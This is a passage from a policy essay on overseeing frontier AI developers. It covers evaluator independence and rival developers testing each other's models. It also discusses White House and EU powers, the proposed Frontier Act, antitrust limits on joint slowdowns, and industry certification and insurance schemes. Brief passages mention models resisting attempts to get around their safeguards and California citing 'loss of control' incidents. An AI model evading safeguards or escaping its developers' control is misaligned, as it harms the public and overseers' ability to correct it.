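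Developers also have far more secrets than utilities. Information about how a company trained a model can help an evaluator judge the model's dangers, but it can also help a rival copy the model. That is why Anthropic keeps the design of its models from METR, and why the companies discussed having their own staff watch the evaluators at work. They also discussed barring evaluators from working at two developers at the same time.

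Limiting each evaluator to one developer would protect secrets, but the evaluator could not tell whether that developer's controls were unusually weak. INPO's staff can judge this for a nuclear plant because they can compare it with all the others.

Few people are both qualified to inspect AI developers and independent of them. Most people who know the technology learned it by working for a developer, and the companies keep hiring those who didn't. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* reports that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median pay of an American professor in fields such as economics.

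Competing AI developers have inspected each other once, in a limited way, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models in 2025 and published the results. Anthropic found worrying behavior in two of OpenAI's models, particularly over misuse, and OpenAI found that Anthropic's models did less well at resisting some attempts to get around their safeguards (PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*). So rivals can criticize each other without a public quarrel. But neither company examined the other's internal operations, and OpenAI's new model, GPT-5, was not available for the tests.

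These obstacles don't rule out grades, because INPO's grades depend on judgment too. METR might be able to try something similar, since it works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. It could first rank companies on simpler questions, such as whether they give evaluators the access they promised and whether they fix the faults that evaluators find. As of November, the companies had not given it a mandate to rank them, and their chief executives had no private meeting like INPO's for comparing results.

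### Governments that could stop a developer

No American agency has the legal power over AI models that the NRC has over nuclear reactors, but in June 2026 the White House told OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6's public release. Altman told his staff that the government would approve customers one by one during a preview. According to Transformer, concerns about hacking had also blocked the release of Anthropic's Fable model earlier that month.

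This is real leverage, because a delay costs a developer sales. But the government had no published standard for a safe model, so a developer did not know what evidence would satisfy it. INPO's accreditation satisfies the NRC's training rules, but a good report from METR does not get a developer a faster release. Trump signed an executive order on June 2 that set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

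Congress could make the power formal. The Frontier Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the government suspend the development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reported the bill in July. It also reported that the head of CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models, had resigned after three months in the job. Inspectors and stable leadership matter as much as legal powers, because a regulator can misjudge a plant it has the power to close, as the NRC did with Davis-Besse.

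*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) goes further and proposes five principles for a law. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or selling it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block an unsafe one. The law would give evaluators employee-like access. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, and could not go beyond certain capabilities until its safeguards had improved.

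Anthropic planned to try a 14-day waiting period on its own. The difference between 14 days and 60 suggests how much more a company would accept if its rivals had to do the same. Critics want more, including Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI and wrote that Congress must ban AI "too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026)).

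The European Commission already has stronger formal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and limit its availability in the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The maximum fine, 3% of a year's sales, equals only about 11 days of sales. A developer that expected a safety precaution to cost it three weeks of sales would lose less by paying the fine, even if it was sure to be caught. Withdrawal from the European market is a more serious threat because the loss continues until the company complies. But the threat depends on the Commission being willing to take a popular product away from European businesses, and withdrawal does not affect a model that a company uses only for its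 own research in America.

Illinois has an audit law for AI developers. An auditor with a legal mandate is harder to dismiss than one whose access depends on an agreement with the company. The law's effect will depend largely on whether Congress overrides state laws. Amodei wants federal law to set minimum requirements and let states add stricter ones.

Courts can also penalize a developer after an incident. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Companies that break the accord may face some legal risk, because the FTC can act against deceptive practices and could argue that a company deceived its customers by publicly promising audits and then avoiding them.

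### What antitrust law allows

Antitrust law allows developers to share warnings but makes agreeing on a slowdown risky. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, such as the signature of an attack. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes this as a useful model for AI safety, but notes that it does not settle whether rivals can coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

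A joint slowdown is harder to defend because it limits what the industry produces. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026) that a court could treat one as an agreement to restrict output under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, and that existing legal protections cover such agreements only in part. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, disagrees, arguing that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and competition, and that the law protects restrictions that support a legitimate joint project (Clubic, *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*).

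European car makers worked together on technology to cut emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. A common minimum standard for AI safety would leave each developer free to do more. If the developers also agreed not to exceed it, as the car makers did with the emissions law, customers would lose the benefit of competition on safety.

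Minimum standards can also shut out rivals. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company helping to set the safety threshold for a type of model influences whether and when a competitor's model can meet it. A cofounder of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, objected to companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver" (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

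Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. FTC Chairman Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption together. OpenAI, which had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, said the three companies needed no waiver for those talks. These positions are compatible if the talks covered testing and threats but not how fast to build.

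The companies still lack clear written guidance on cooperating with competitors, because the government withdrew its general guidelines in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. A company can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to a specific plan. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have also proposed protection for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Their proposal was reportedly part of the annual defense bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. It would protect the kind of warnings Forum members already exchange, but not an agreement to slow down or to penalize a company.

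Penalties would be the hardest thing for developers to agree on, because fining a rival or refusing to deal with it can look like an attempt to harm a competitor. NEIL wrote INPO's grades into its policies, but the utilities had little competition to restrict. AI developers would face less legal risk if a law set the rule and a government agency imposed the penalty, since a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its rivals.

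### Lessons from aviation and nuclear power

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power. From these, the researchers derive five recommendations for industry groups, including the Frontier Model Forum, and two for national regulators. They argue that voluntary programs can use developers' own expertise to reduce risks without overburdening them.

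Under aviation's best-known voluntary program, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it promptly. It gives up some fines but learns about dangers that would otherwise go unreported.

Voluntary programs may work less well for AI developers, because both industries had a strong regulator behind theirs. Pilots report mistakes under an amnesty because they fear the penalty it removes, so a developer with little to fear from a regulator would gain little from an amnesty. Trade secrets would also make developers slower than utilities to share their mistakes.

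A supporter of voluntary programs can reply that AI developers already have reasons to want protection, since they face lawsuits, the FTC's inquiry and the Commission's new powers. A confidential system for reporting incidents inside AI companies could offer some protection in return for prompt reports. Regulators would have to exclude deliberate violations from this protection and keep enough penalties in place to make the offer worth taking.

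### An industry consortium that certifies developers

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), from the research organization RAND, examines seven American programs that make companies follow security standards in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It mainly covers security, such as preventing the theft or misuse of a model, and does not assess whether a model might act against its developer's wishes.

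One of RAND's options is an industry-run consortium. A developer would register its model, assess its own security and then hire an outside auditor. A committee would review the audit and list certified models in a public registry. If the developer fell short, the consortium could order corrections, suspend or withdraw the certificate, and publish the failure.

That last power would go beyond both older programs, since INPO keeps its grades secret and the chemical association never expelled anyone for breaking its code. But Mitch and colleagues think that, of the three certification or licensing schemes they compare, the consortium would give companies the weakest incentives to join. They expect it to set lenient standards to avoid deterring companies. The table gives their ratings for all four options.

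| Option | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | High |
| Authorization to sell AI to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry consortium | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation with the government | Low | Low | Low |

In the consortium's favor, they argue that companies may follow rules more sincerely if they helped write them, and that developers' engineers know which controls are practical. Responsible Care gives reason for doubt, because its members wrote their own code and outside certification had no detectable effect on their accidents.

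Customers could strengthen AI developers' weak incentive to get certified. Ford pushed the chemical industry toward outside audits by requiring certificates from its suppliers, and federal agencies could do the same by buying AI only from certified developers. This would combine two of RAND's options. It would not affect a developer that doesn't want government business, and an agency that badly wanted an uncertified model would be tempted to make an exception.

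### An insurer owned by the developers

Trout wants Congress to require the major developers to insure against catastrophes, which ordinary policies usually exclude. He hopes this would lead them to form a mutual like NEIL. He would not let a developer use an insurer that it alone owned, because the money would still be the developer's own and no outsider would check its behavior. The requirement would not cover routine faults, because customers already punish companies for them.

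In the invented example used earlier, a company facing competition would not buy the $30 million precaution unless its expected penalty reached $118 million. Suppose an accident would also do $5 billion of harm to the public, and the law makes the company pay for that harm and insure against it. An insurer that priced the risk correctly would charge the company $50 million less for taking the precaution, which would raise its gain from the precaution from $12 million to $62 million.

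That is enough to make a company without competitors buy the precaution. With competition, the incentive is still $68 million too small, because no insurance premium accounts for the profit the company makes by releasing its product sooner. To make the company buy the precaution, the insurer would have to refuse cover. If insurance were mandatory, a developer without cover could not legally operate, so the insurer would have some of the power the NRC has over a reactor.

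The risk from AI is hard to price because there has been no AI catastrophe from which to estimate the odds. Nuclear insurers estimated their odds better than the government did, but they were judging an unusually stable technology, whereas AI models change every few months. A mutual insurer could still manage with a poor estimate if it could collect more money from its members after an accident. But a disaster at one developer could make customers abandon the others, who would then owe large sums just as their sales collapsed.

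Critics of regulation by insurance also have evidence from other industries. Trout cites cases in which insurers charged too little to win business, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. A single mutual would have no rival insurers to undercut, and its members would pay for one another's accidents, so they would have reason to insist on honest inspections. But the members are also competitors, and each would worry that inspectors might pass its secrets to the others. The mutual would need its own permanent staff and strict limits on what members could see.

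Another objection to insurance is that Congress might treat it as a substitute for safety rules, though the nuclear industry had both. Trout does not expect developers to form the mutual without a mandate, so his plan depends on Congress as much as the Frontier Act does. If Congress would pass only one of them, the Frontier Act's power to suspend a dangerous model would have the advantage of taking effect without waiting for an insurer to form, but the government would have to use that power even when it was worried about falling behind China.
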